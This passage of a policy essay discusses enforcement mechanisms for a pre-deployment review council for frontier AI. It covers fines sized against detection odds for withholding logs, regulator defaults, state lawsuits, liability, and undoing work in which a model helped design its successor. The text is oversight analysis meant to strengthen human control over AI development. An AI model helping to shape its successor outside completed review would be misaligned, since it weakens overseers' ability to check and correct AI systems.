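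This works only if someone notices that logs are missing. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators who could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, but Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not given the full access they promised. An employee who knew about the missing logs would need a safe way to tell the council. An executive should also have to sign a statement that the file is complete, because a named person takes more care than a legal department.

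A fine for withholding data has to be large. If withholding is worth *G* to the company and the chance of detection is *q*, a fine *F* removes the incentive only when *qF* is greater than *G*. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine must be more than four times the gain. A company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars by starting a month early would have to face a fine of a billion or more. Legislators might find it easier to let the regulator suspend the model until the company produces the logs.

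If the omission came to light on day 70, after the company had started work, the council could reopen the review. By then the model might have helped design part of its successor. The regulator could order the company to discard that work, although proving which parts the model had influenced would be hard.

### When the government ignores the vote

In another version, the company cooperates and the council votes 42 to 16, but the regulator has not answered by the end of day 57. If the council were only advisory, the company could start work on day 60. If the law required an answer but set no default, the council could sue and might win months later. With a default, the extension takes effect on day 58, and the company must wait until day 90 or persuade the regulator to reply.

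A hostile government would be more likely to give a poor reply than no reply. It could write that a delay would help China. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force has said that slowing down would not stop rivals from advancing, according to MeriTalk. A court could ask for evidence for the government's claim, but judges usually defer to the executive on national security and would probably accept a weak answer.

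The government could also decline to enforce an extension that had taken effect. To prepare for this, the law can let state attorneys general sue the company, as California's has sued OpenAI. Liability would also help, provided that Congress kept companies liable for harm they cause by failing to exercise reasonable care, as Amodei proposes. If the model later caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could show a jury that 42 people had heard the evidence and asked the company to wait. A careful company might therefore keep to the 90 days even when the government would let it go ahead.

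None of this would work if Congress gave the company immunity or repealed the council's powers. The members could still publish their findings and testify at hearings, but voters would have to punish the government for ignoring them.
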